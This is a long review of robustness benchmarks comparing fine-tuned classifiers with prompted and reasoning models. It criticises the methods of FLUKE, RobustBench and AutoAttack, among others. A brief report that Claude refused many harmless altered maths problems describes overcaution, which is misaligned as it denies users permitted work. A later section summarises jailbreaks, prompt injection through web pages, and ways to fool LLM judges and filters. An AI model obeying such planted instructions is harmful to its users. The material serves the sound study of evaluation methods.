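The worst corruption wiped out all the accuracy the model had gained from the image on MMMU-Pro, but only about half on MMBench. The drop alone would suggest the opposite, because it was more than three times as large on MMBench. The MMMU-Pro figures are rough, since Saxena and colleagues used a sample of 532 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points on a single accuracy. This noise also shows in the average over all 133 conditions, where corrupting the images slightly improved the model's MMMU-Pro score.

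A classifier has no equivalent of accuracy without an image except the accuracy of guessing, which is close to zero on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two kinds of model therefore have different accuracy floors as well as different tasks. Fitting a line or plane can't adjust for these differences, because there is no shared reference test on which to plot both kinds of model.

VLM-RobustBench is still useful for comparing vision-language models with one another, and it found failures that people would not expect from looking at the images. On MMBench, a mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Designers who want to include classifiers in the comparison have to give the vision-language models a classification task instead. LAION-C did this by giving GPT-4o and Gemini a list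 of 16 categories and asking for one word. Both kinds of model are then tested on the same images with the same possible answers, but the general-purpose model is tested on a task that few of its users would give it.

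## Language tasks: fine-tuned, prompted and reasoning models compared

Researchers can give a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted language model the same test when the task is to assign a text one of a few labels, and several teams have done so. Neither kind of model is consistently more robust, and some of the reported differences come from how the experimenters scored the answers or ran the models.

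### FLUKE

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made small edits to existing test items and compared how eight models handled the two versions. Four of the tasks suit both kinds of model:

- entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places, organisations and so on in Wikipedia sentences
- coreference, which means deciding which of two candidates a pronoun refers to
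- dialogue contradiction, which means deciding whether the last line of a conversation contradicts what came before
- sentiment, which means deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative

GPT-4o wrote 17 types of edits, including misspellings, changed capitals, passive voice, negation, casual style and Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. The passive-voice edit turns "Billy beat Tommy" into "Tommy was beaten by Billy".

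Paid annotators then checked the edits in two rounds. In the first, they rejected edits that read badly or weren't of the intended type, keeping 50% to 93% depending on the type. In the second, they did the task themselves on the edited text without seeing the original label. FLUKE used their answers to update labels where the edit had changed the correct answer, and to drop items with no clear answer. This left about 100 edited items per type for each task. FLUKE didn't use any model's errors to select items, so it avoids the selection effect that makes ANLI unfair to RoBERTa.

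The team fine-tuned three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (110 to 220 million parameters), on each task's training data. The other five models received only instructions. Of these, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the largest Llama 3.1 answered directly, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are reasoning models.

Otmakhova and colleagues score instability as

$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model gets original item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the edited version. $U$ is the percentage of items on which the model switches between right and wrong, and lower is better. In entity recognition, where an answer can be partly right, $o_i$ and $m_i$ are scores between 0 and 1.

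| Average $U$ over the 17 types of edit | Entity recognition | Coreference | Dialogue contradiction | Sentiment | Plain average of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.4 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| T5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
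| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 9.0 |

GPT-5 was the steadiest model on coreference and sentiment but less steady than all three small models on entity recognition. R1 was the least steady on entity recognition, and across the four tasks it did no better than BERT.

Otmakhova and colleagues also publish averages across all their tasks, and these favour the reasoning models much more (5.3 for GPT-5 and 6.5 for R1, against 8.4 for BERT). But the averages don't cover the same tasks for every model. For example, BERT's figure for negation matches the average of dialogue and sentiment alone, while GPT-5's also includes arithmetic problems, on which GPT-5 did well and BERT wasn't tested.

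Results also differ widely between types of edit, which the averages don't show. Putting coreference items into the passive voice changed the result on 35.8% of items for BERT but only 9.5% for GPT-5, while negation affected the two models about equally (25.5% and 22.4%). One small model can't represent the others, either. On coreference items rewritten in Singlish, BERT ($U$ = 8.3) was much steadier than GPT-2 (26.9), and also steadier than GPT-4o (24.5).

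On most tasks, fluent rewording caused more instability than typing errors. A benchmark that uses only scrambled letters, the easiest edit to automate, would therefore miss much of this instability.

GPT-4o didn't seem to have an advantage on edits it wrote itself. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it wrote each type of edit and how well it handled that type. It also wasn't unusually steady compared with the other prompted models.

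### What the instability score counts

$U$ counts improvements as failures. If rewording causes a model to get 12 of 100 items wrong that it previously got right, and corrects none, its $U$ is 12 and its accuracy falls by 12 points. If rewording causes six new errors and corrects six others, $U$ is still 12 but accuracy doesn't change. Otmakhova and colleagues reason that a model which gets an item right only after rewording still depends on the wording. That is a sensible definition of instability, but someone worried about losing accuracy needs a different measure.

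The difference matters most on entity recognition. The edit with by far the highest $U$ there (25.8 on average) replaces names with ones from regions that are probably underrepresented in training data. In most cases, the new names were *easier* for the models to mark.

Some edits also change the correct answer. Swapping the two people in a coreference item did so 82% of the time, and negation did so 49% of the time. A model has to change its answer to get those items right. Missing a "not" is a different fault from changing an answer because of a typo, so a benchmark should report the two separately.

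Random variation in the answers is a bigger problem for the comparison with reasoning models. A language model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0 it nearly always picks the most likely next word. At 1 it samples each word according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The team ran GPT-4o, Claude and Llama at 0, but GPT-5 and R1 at their default of 1.

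Suppose an edit has no effect whatever, and the model's chance of getting item $i$ right is $p_i$ each time. The two attempts disagree if one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

A model with a 95% chance on every item would have a $U$ of 9.5 without any edits.

The entity-recognition results seem to contain this kind of noise. GPT-5's $U$ is at least 6.3 on all 17 types of edit and R1's is at least 8.2, while each of the other six models scores 2.2 or lower on at least one type. A harmless edit should barely change a stable model's answers, so a high minimum suggests that the answers vary even without an edit. On sentiment, GPT-5 scored exactly 0 on several types of edit, so temperature doesn't cause this noise on every task. A list of names probably leaves more room for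 variation than the single digit used for sentiment.

To check whether the edits cause the instability, a tester could run the unedited items twice and compare the instability between those two runs with the instability after an edit. Otmakhova and colleagues don't report such a run, so the evidence for their finding that reasoning models are less robust at entity recognition is weak until someone does one.

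Having only about 100 items per type also introduces sampling error. On misspelt coreference items, $U$ is 11.2 for BERT (interval 6.4 to 19.0) and 7.1 for GPT-5 (3.5 to 14.0), so the test can't separate the two models. For the passive voice, the intervals are well apart (26.9 to 45.8 for BERT and 5.1 to 17.0 for GPT-5).

The published intervals overstate the uncertainty in the table's averages. FLUKE gives BERT's coreference average as 12.7, with an interval from 7.9 to 20.3, but those limits are averages of the limits of 17 separate intervals. If the roughly 1,700 pairs of items were independent, the average would be uncertain by about plus or minus 1.6 points. The pairs probably aren't fully independent, but GPT-5's five-point lead over BERT on coreference is still hard to attribute to chance.

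### Source drop and target drop

FLUKE edits individual sentences, but a deployed model more often has to handle text from a new *domain*, such as reviews of a different kind of product. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual way of measuring the resulting loss in performance fails to separate two things.

A model can lose accuracy on new data because the data is harder, as well as because the model lacks robustness. Suppose a classifier trained on a parcel firm's messages gets 90% of that firm's messages right and 75% of a bank's. If a classifier trained on the bank's own messages gets only 80% of them right, then 10 of the 15 points were lost because the bank's messages are harder to classify.

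Write $SS$ for the score when training and testing on the source domain, $TT$ for the score when training and testing on the target domain, and $ST$ for the score when training on the source and testing on the target. Then

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

The source drop exceeds the target drop by $SS - TT$, which is simply how much harder the new domain is.

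| New domain | Parcel-trained sorter ($ST$) | Sorter trained on the new domain ($TT$) | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 75% | 80% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Hotel | 75% | 70% | 15 points | −5 points |

The sorter trained on parcel messages does better on the hotel's messages than the sorter trained on the hotel's own, so it's odd to call it fragile. Yet its source drop, the fall from its score on parcel messages, is the same for the hotel as for the bank.

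Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks with five or six natural domains each, such as books, games and airlines for sentiment. They tested 12 fine-tuned models and nine prompted ones, in over 14,000 combinations of model, setting and shift. For the prompted models, which were given a few worked examples, a shift meant that these examples came from a different domain than the test item.

The table compares GPT-4, given four examples, with the fine-tuned model that did best on development data. The scores for the last three tasks measure how similar the model's text is to a reference text, and the others are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and spurious answers.

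| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Sentiment about particular features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Summarising | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
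| Writing titles | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

GPT-4's score dropped less in the new domain than the fine-tuned model's on nearly every task, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust. But GPT-4 scored higher than the fine-tuned model in the new domain on only three of the seven tasks. A firm that needs to answer questions about unfamiliar documents would have been better off with the fine-tuned model, even though its score dropped more.

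The largest drop was on the task of finding which features of a product a reviewer liked or disliked. The fine-tuned model fell by 27 points and ended up level with GPT-4, presumably because some of what it had learned about features and labels applied only to the domain it was trained on.

The test design also makes the shift milder for GPT-4. Only the four examples in its prompt change, whereas a fine-tuned model has had all its parameters adjusted to the source domain. GPT-4 may well have trained on text from every domain in the test, too. Its small drop shows that the choice of examples matters little, but isn't evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar domain.

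Measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the new domain, which a firm often doesn't have. A benchmark designer can measure it by collecting equal amounts of data for each domain and using every domain as both source and target. The average source drop and the average target drop are then equal, because each domain's difficulty counts equally in both directions. The two averages differ when the benchmark only tests shifts towards harder data, as purpose-built "challenge sets" usually do.

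### Earlier results on question answering

The pattern of high scores on the reference dataset and similar scores on other datasets already appeared in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which tested more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. The study used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the reference and measured effective robustness on the other 15, whose sources included news articles, Amazon reviews and biomedical papers.

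Fully fine-tuned models of every design followed a single trend. Special training for robustness didn't lift them above it, and among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size made little difference. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples were well above the trend. The effective robustness of GPT-style models fell as the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune them rose from 16 to 1,024.

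These gains are open to the objection that Shi and colleagues later raised about CLIP, because SQuAD, the only reference test, matched the training data of the fine-tuned models but not of the prompted ones. The raw scores avoid this problem. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) cites another early comparison in which fine-tuned models also lost their lead outside their own domain.

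FLUKE's results agree with these studies on coreference, where most prompted models were steadier than the fine-tuned ones, and largely on sentiment, with Claude 3.5 as the exception. Like Calderon and colleagues, FLUKE also finds that the task matters at least as much as the kind of model. Its entity-recognition results don't agree with these studies, but the noise makes the reasoning models' scores on that task hard to interpret.

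The rankings in the older studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the studies include no reasoning models and nothing newer than 2023. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's comparison of BERT and its relatives with Grok 4.7 is more recent but covers only one reasoning model.

### Tasks that small classifiers cannot attempt

A BERT classifier only chooses between labels, so it can't write a solution to a mathematics problem or a letter that meets a list of requirements. A benchmark designer who picks a task like these is therefore also choosing to test general-purpose models.

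Otmakhova and colleagues applied 13 of their edit types to GSM8K and to IFEval, a set of writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as "use 2 bullet points". They tested only the five large models.

| Average $U$ | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

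The reasoning models were the steadiest on mathematics but had no general advantage in following instructions. Negation was the hardest edit on both tasks. In one GSM8K problem, for example, the edit changes the number of pupils who *are* on a sports team to the number who are *not*, which changes the answer. The models' average $U$ on such items was 12.8, compared with 0.8 for misspellings. Larger versions of Llama were steadier up to a point. Average $U$ on GSM8K fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, then rose to 5.5 with 405 billion.

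The most relevant results for newer models come from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which alters problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that a program can reverse exactly. Some alterations insert "not not" before words or write the words in reverse order. Others lay the text out in a zigzag on a grid or interleave it letter by letter with a second problem. The numbers and answers stay the same, and the prompt explains how the text was altered.

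Golikov and colleagues describe the hosted models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus) as largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Five reasoning models with downloadable weights and 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did much worse. Their average accuracy dropped by up to 54%, and by up to 100% on some alterations.

It's less clear what these drops measure. Claude's refusals lower its score but aren't evidence of how well it does mathematics. For the other models, the altered test adds a decoding task, so a model may fail because it loses its place in the grid and not because the change disrupts its reasoning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also criticises the benchmark for using ciphers and reversals instead of natural variation, and for having only one level of intensity. The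 benchmark can still show that a model's skill depends on ordinary formatting, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will fail in use, because few users will type an equation backwards.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models all became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the hosted ones held up better. Because the problems were unaltered, decoding can't explain the drop. The setup is also closer to ordinary use, since people do ask a model to handle several things at once.

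Changing the numbers in a problem is a simpler test of whether a model can repeat its reasoning. In an example from Barker and colleagues, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The altered version changes the numbers to 30 friends and a fifth as many, and a program recomputes the total as 36. The team started with problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved, and kept the altered versions that passed automatic checks.

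| Model | Accuracy on 732 altered GSM8K problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, the drops were between 0 and 3.4 points.

Barker and colleagues count every drop from 100%, because GPT-OSS had solved all the original problems. The other two models hadn't. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it can have solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 that survived the checks were typical of those, Gemma's real drop would be at most about 12 points, less than half the reported figure. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's would be at most about 7. (The surviving problems may be easier than average, in which case the drops would be larger.)

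Even the figure for GPT-OSS is probably too high. The team selected problems that GPT-OSS had solved once, and it might miss some of them on a second attempt, even with the numbers unchanged. This is the reverse of the selection effect in ANLI, because choosing problems a model has solved guarantees it a perfect starting score. Some altered problems may also be faulty despite the checks, which would lower the scores of all three models.

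### Whether reasoning makes a model more robust

FLUKE can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in many other ways. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compares models with and without default reasoning on a graduate economics exam. It reports that adding a red herring that left the problem and its answer unchanged lowered accuracy by about 12 points in both groups. When they failed, models without default reasoning settled on one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered between answers.

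In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used images to make a better-controlled comparison between reasoning models and the models they were built from. They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 pictures, and people checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Drop with a distracting detail |
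|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before reasoning training | 80.0% | 6.3 points |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9–83.4% | 8.1–12.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, without reasoning | 84.8% | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 85.0% | 4.0 points |

All six reasoning versions lost more than their counterparts. Five of them share the same counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL, so their results aren't independent. If Qwen2.5-VL's drop was small by chance, all five look worse by comparison. The same reasoning versions handled blur and noise about as well as the models they came from, so the extra weakness seems specific to distracting content. Sun and colleagues also found that the distracting detail often appeared in the reasoning behind wrong answers.

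These models were fairly small, and the result may not carry over to text or to larger models. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points on the same pictures and GPT-4o lost 7.5. For now, a designer shouldn't assume that reasoning makes a model more or less robust, and should test versions with and without reasoning where a developer offers both.

### Settings that become part of the tested model

A fine-tuned BERT always gives the same answer to the same input. The tester has to report how they trained it, including the random seed, but has few choices to make after that. A prompted model's robustness score reflects both the model and the many choices the tester makes when running it.

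The wording of the prompt can change which model looks best. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports rank correlations for models on multiple-choice tests under small changes to the prompt. A correlation of 1 means the order of the models stays the same. Dropping common words such as "the" gave a correlation of 0.80 when the prompt contained no worked examples and 0.93 when it did. A tester should therefore write several prompts before seeing any results, use the same ones for the clean and the changed items, and report the range of scores as well as the average.

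It also matters how much the model is told about the change. Golikov and colleagues tell the model exactly how they altered the text, so their scores apply to a model that has been warned. Otmakhova and colleagues tried warning GPT-5 about each edit and found no consistent benefit. On IFEval, the model sometimes mistook the warning for another instruction. Real users rarely point out their typos, so a benchmark meant to represent them shouldn't warn the model about typos either.

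Worked examples can help a model, but they can also make it more dependent on the domain they came from. Calderon and colleagues found that more examples usually raised accuracy on both familiar and new domains, but sometimes slightly widened the accuracy gap between the two. The report should give the number of examples, their source and their order. It should also state whether they include changed items, because showing a model three misspelt examples before testing it on misspelt text is a light form of training on the test.

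A limit on reasoning length can by itself make a model less accurate on altered problems than on clean ones. Testers usually set a maximum number of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, for a model's output. Suppose a model gets 90% of the problems it finishes right, clean or altered, but runs out of tokens on 2% of the clean problems and 20% of the altered ones. If the tester counts unfinished answers as wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 88.2% on the clean problems to 72% on the altered ones, entirely because of the limit.

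Token limits differ widely between studies. Otmakhova and colleagues allowed GPT-5 and R1 4,096 tokens, while Golikov and colleagues allowed about 32,000 for altered problems and counted answers that reached the maximum as failures. A tester should report the limit, the reasoning-effort setting and the share of unfinished answers, with separate shares for clean and changed items. Running the test at two limits shows whether a drop in performance shrinks at the higher limit. If it does, the model can handle the change but needs more tokens to do so, which only some users will accept.

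When a model's answers vary between runs, the tester has to decide how to combine them. Average accuracy over several runs estimates how often a single answer will be right, which is the relevant figure for a product that answers once. Scoring the most common answer tests a different, more expensive system that runs the model several times per question. It might correct the errors of a reasoning model that switches between a right and a wrong answer, but it would not help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

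Repeating the runs doesn't make up for having few problems. With $n$ problems and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the average accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems in the chance of success and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs reduce only the part with $k$ in it. If a model always solves 70 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 30, then its accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points as an estimate for similar problems, however often the tester repeats them. A report should give $n$ and $k$ separately, so that readers don't take 16 attempts at 30 problems for 480 problems.

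Of all the settings, testers have the least control over the model's version. FLUKE's documentation identifies GPT-4o by a dated release, but lists GPT-5 and R1 only as "gpt-5" and "deepseek-r1". A provider can change the model behind such a name, and then nobody can repeat the test. Testers should record the most specific version name available, the provider and the dates of the runs, and keep the raw answers. They should also run the clean and changed items in the same period, since a model update between the two runs would look like an effect of the changes to the items. If the weights can be downloaded, as with a fine-tuned BERT, testers can simply save them.

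## Worst-case attacks on small and large models

Most of the tests so far use changes that the designer fixed in advance. An attacker instead picks whichever change does the most damage to the model at hand. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of test items that a model gets right under every permitted change:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big]$$

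Here $S(x_i)$ is the set of permitted versions of item $x_i$, including the original, and the bracket is 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it isn't. The model gets no credit for an item if it answers any version incorrectly.

Each CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. If each value may move by up to 8 in either direction, one photograph has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, which is too many to test. Testers therefore estimate worst-case accuracy by finding upper and lower bounds.

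### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches for a version of a test item that the model gets wrong. Finding one proves that the model fails that item in the worst case, but a better search might find versions that the attack missed, so accuracy under attack is only an *upper bound* on worst-case accuracy.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. One way to get it is to calculate the range that each value inside the network can take when the pixels vary within the limit. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer is safe. These calculations tend to overestimate the ranges, so they fail to certify some items that are in fact safe. The share of items with a certified right answer is therefore a *lower bound*:

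$$A_{\text{certified}} \;\leq\; A_{\text{worst}} \;\leq\; A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 92 of 100 photographs right, an attack breaks 38 of those, and a certificate covers 40. The worst-case accuracy is then between 40% and 54%, because the other 14 correctly classified photographs survived this attack but could still fail under another.

In the documentation of *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test a classifier from 2019 that gets 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures right. A simple attack leaves 29 correct (58%). A stronger attack leaves 27 correct after its first stage and 26 (52%) after its second. The stronger attack lowers the upper bound on the same classifier's robustness, so a tester who had stopped at the simple attack would have reported six percentage points of robustness that the classifier didn't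 have.

### RobustBench and the advantages of small open classifiers

RobustBench's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and lets an attack change each colour value by at most 8 steps. Changes that small don't alter what the image shows, so the correct answer stays the same. Anyone can download the ranked models and compute their gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error. An attacker can use the gradients to choose changes likely to cause a mistake, instead of trying changes at random.

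The standard attack, AutoAttack, combines four searches. Three use gradients and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. A picture counts as right only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, shows why a common attack was needed. It re-tested published defences and, in all but one of 49 cases, got a lower accuracy than their inventors had reported. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In an early version of the ranking in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, four published defences scored below 2% under attack, although they got about 90% of unaltered pictures right.

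RobustBench also restricts which defences it accepts. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation during inference. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the errors. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, but the ranking mostly reports how models perform under attack rather than what has been proven about them.

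As of May 2026, the documentation ranked a 2024 network called WideResNet-94-16 first, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. An ordinarily trained classifier gets 94.78% on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack. The top score under attack was 65.87% in late 2020, so the best models gained about eight points in four years. No model on the list is newer than 2024.

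Even these scores can fall. MeanSparse modifies a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from RobustBench, lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. RobustBench's documentation now lists the same network at 73.10%, below the unmodified WideResNet-94-16. All six MeanSparse models in the documentation score slightly lower than their unmodified counterparts. Someone probably found a stronger attack, since RobustBench aims to show the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved. If so, MeanSparse had appeared to improve robustness because earlier attacks were too weak, and researchers could correct the score only because they had the exact network to attack again.

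Attacks take a lot of computation even on models of this size. To reduce this, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test pictures and cut the number of search steps from 100 to 40. Fewer steps weaken the search, so its scores are probably a little too high compared with the official ones.

The protection itself also has a cost. Bunzel compared each hardened model's accuracy on ordinary pictures with that of a normally trained network of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 the hardened models were on average 7.6 points less accurate, and on ImageNet 8.5 points. They can also be worse at handling changes that nobody designed to fool them. In another example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier gets 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures right, and three hardened ones get between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Hardening does help on average over all the corruptions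 in that test.)

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the limit of 8 steps allows unrealistically strong attacks, because simple detectors can spot nearly all of the altered pictures. A firm that screens its inputs might therefore be safer than its classifier's score suggests. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that fool both the detector and the classifier, and earlier detectors failed in this way. RobustBench is best treated as a precise measurement of one narrow property, more useful for testing whether a training method works than for estimating the risk to a product.

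### What changes with text and hosted models

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel in an image by an imperceptible amount. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review, as when "hardly a disappointment" becomes "certainly a disappointment". Attack programs try to prevent this by allowing only replacements that another model rates as similar in meaning. But words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so the model may rate them as similar.

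Accuracy under attack may not be a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy if some of the attack's edits change the correct answer. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right and an attack changes its answer on 40 of them, but in 15 of those the edit changed the review's sentiment, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Its accuracy under attack looks like 50%, but the attack only establishes that worst-case accuracy is at most 65%. Invalid edits can make a model look too weak, while a poor search for edits can make it look too strong, and a reader can't tell which error is larger unless people have checked the edits.

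Gradients are also less useful for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. The gradient may indicate that a slightly different internal representation would cause an error, but that representation may not correspond to any word. The search has to try actual words, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

With a hosted general-purpose model, the tester usually can't get gradients. The provider may also filter inputs and outputs, so an attack may fail because of the filter rather than the model's robustness. Many hosted models sample their answers at random, which would break RobustBench's rules and complicates the definition of worst-case accuracy. If a harmful input makes the model fail 1% of the time, an attacker who can try it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, so the tester has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

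### Rando and colleagues on attacks against language models

In *Position* (2025, revised in 2026 for ICML, a machine-learning conference), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that research on attacks has become less able to measure its progress since it moved to large language models. They point out that even the narrow problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the new problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

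Their main example is the *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer has forbidden. An image classifier fails when it gives a wrong label, but someone has to decide whether a jailbreak's output is harmful. Non-experts find it hard to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

The attacker's input to a chatbot has no natural limit either. Researchers limited pixel changes in attacks on image classifiers because replacing a cat with a dog would change the right answer. But a chatbot should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input, so any input counts as a possible attack. Some of these attacks are trivial, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied. Researchers have also considered attackers who can retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train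 it to be wrong.

The worst case is hard to search for without a limit and a clear measure of failure. Automated attacks do better than people against image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people still found worse failures in language models than automated methods did. If the same automated effort gets close to the worst case for a small classifier but not for a language model, the language model will look more robust simply because the upper bound on its robustness is looser.

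The results are also harder to score. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it contains nothing useful to an attacker. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A defence can also score well by refusing every request, so testers have to measure how useful the model remains over an open-ended range of tasks. Unannounced updates to hosted models make scoring harder still.

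These problems affect some attacks on language models more than others. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that it is often easy to check whether such an attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the model sent an email. But the attacker's inputs are still unlimited, and building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work.

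Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a paper is meant to study real security problems or to understand attacks and defences scientifically. In the first case, demonstrating an attack can be worthwhile even if nobody can define harm precisely. In the second, they recommend formal, narrow problems in which researchers can measure progress. They argue that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

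The paper also presents the opposing view, that the field is finally working on the problems that matter. On this view, small pixel changes were always a simplified stand-in for real attacks, and people who attack chatbots don't keep to a limit of 8 steps per colour value. Newer models also seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that a model may fail less often on average and still fail badly against a determined attacker, and that evaluations aren't reliable enough to show how much has improved.

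RobustBench's history supports Rando and colleagues' argument about measurement. Researchers could show that dozens of defences were weaker than claimed because the limit, the models and the definition of failure were all fixed. But solving the narrow problem might not protect a chatbot, and the fog example suggests that protection against one change to a set of pictures may not even help against another. The opposing view is therefore stronger when the aim is to make a particular product safe.

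Large models can also be tested on narrow problems. A designer could give a large open-weight model a task with a few possible answers and limit how the attacker may alter the input. Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as one possible restriction, and say that researchers have mostly avoided such restrictions. Small models make these experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but how precise the problem is depends mainly on how the designer defines the task.

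### A comparison of BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5

A badly set up test can produce meaningless results even with small open models. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) with TextFooler and BERTAttack, another word-replacement program. They report attack success rates of 93.75% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which they conclude are remarkably resilient.

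| Model | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 48% | 3% | 45 of 48 |
| BERT | BERTAttack | 35% | 0% | 7 of 7 |
| RoBERTa | BERTAttack | 35% or 20% | unchanged | 0 of 7 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 35% | 35% | 0 |

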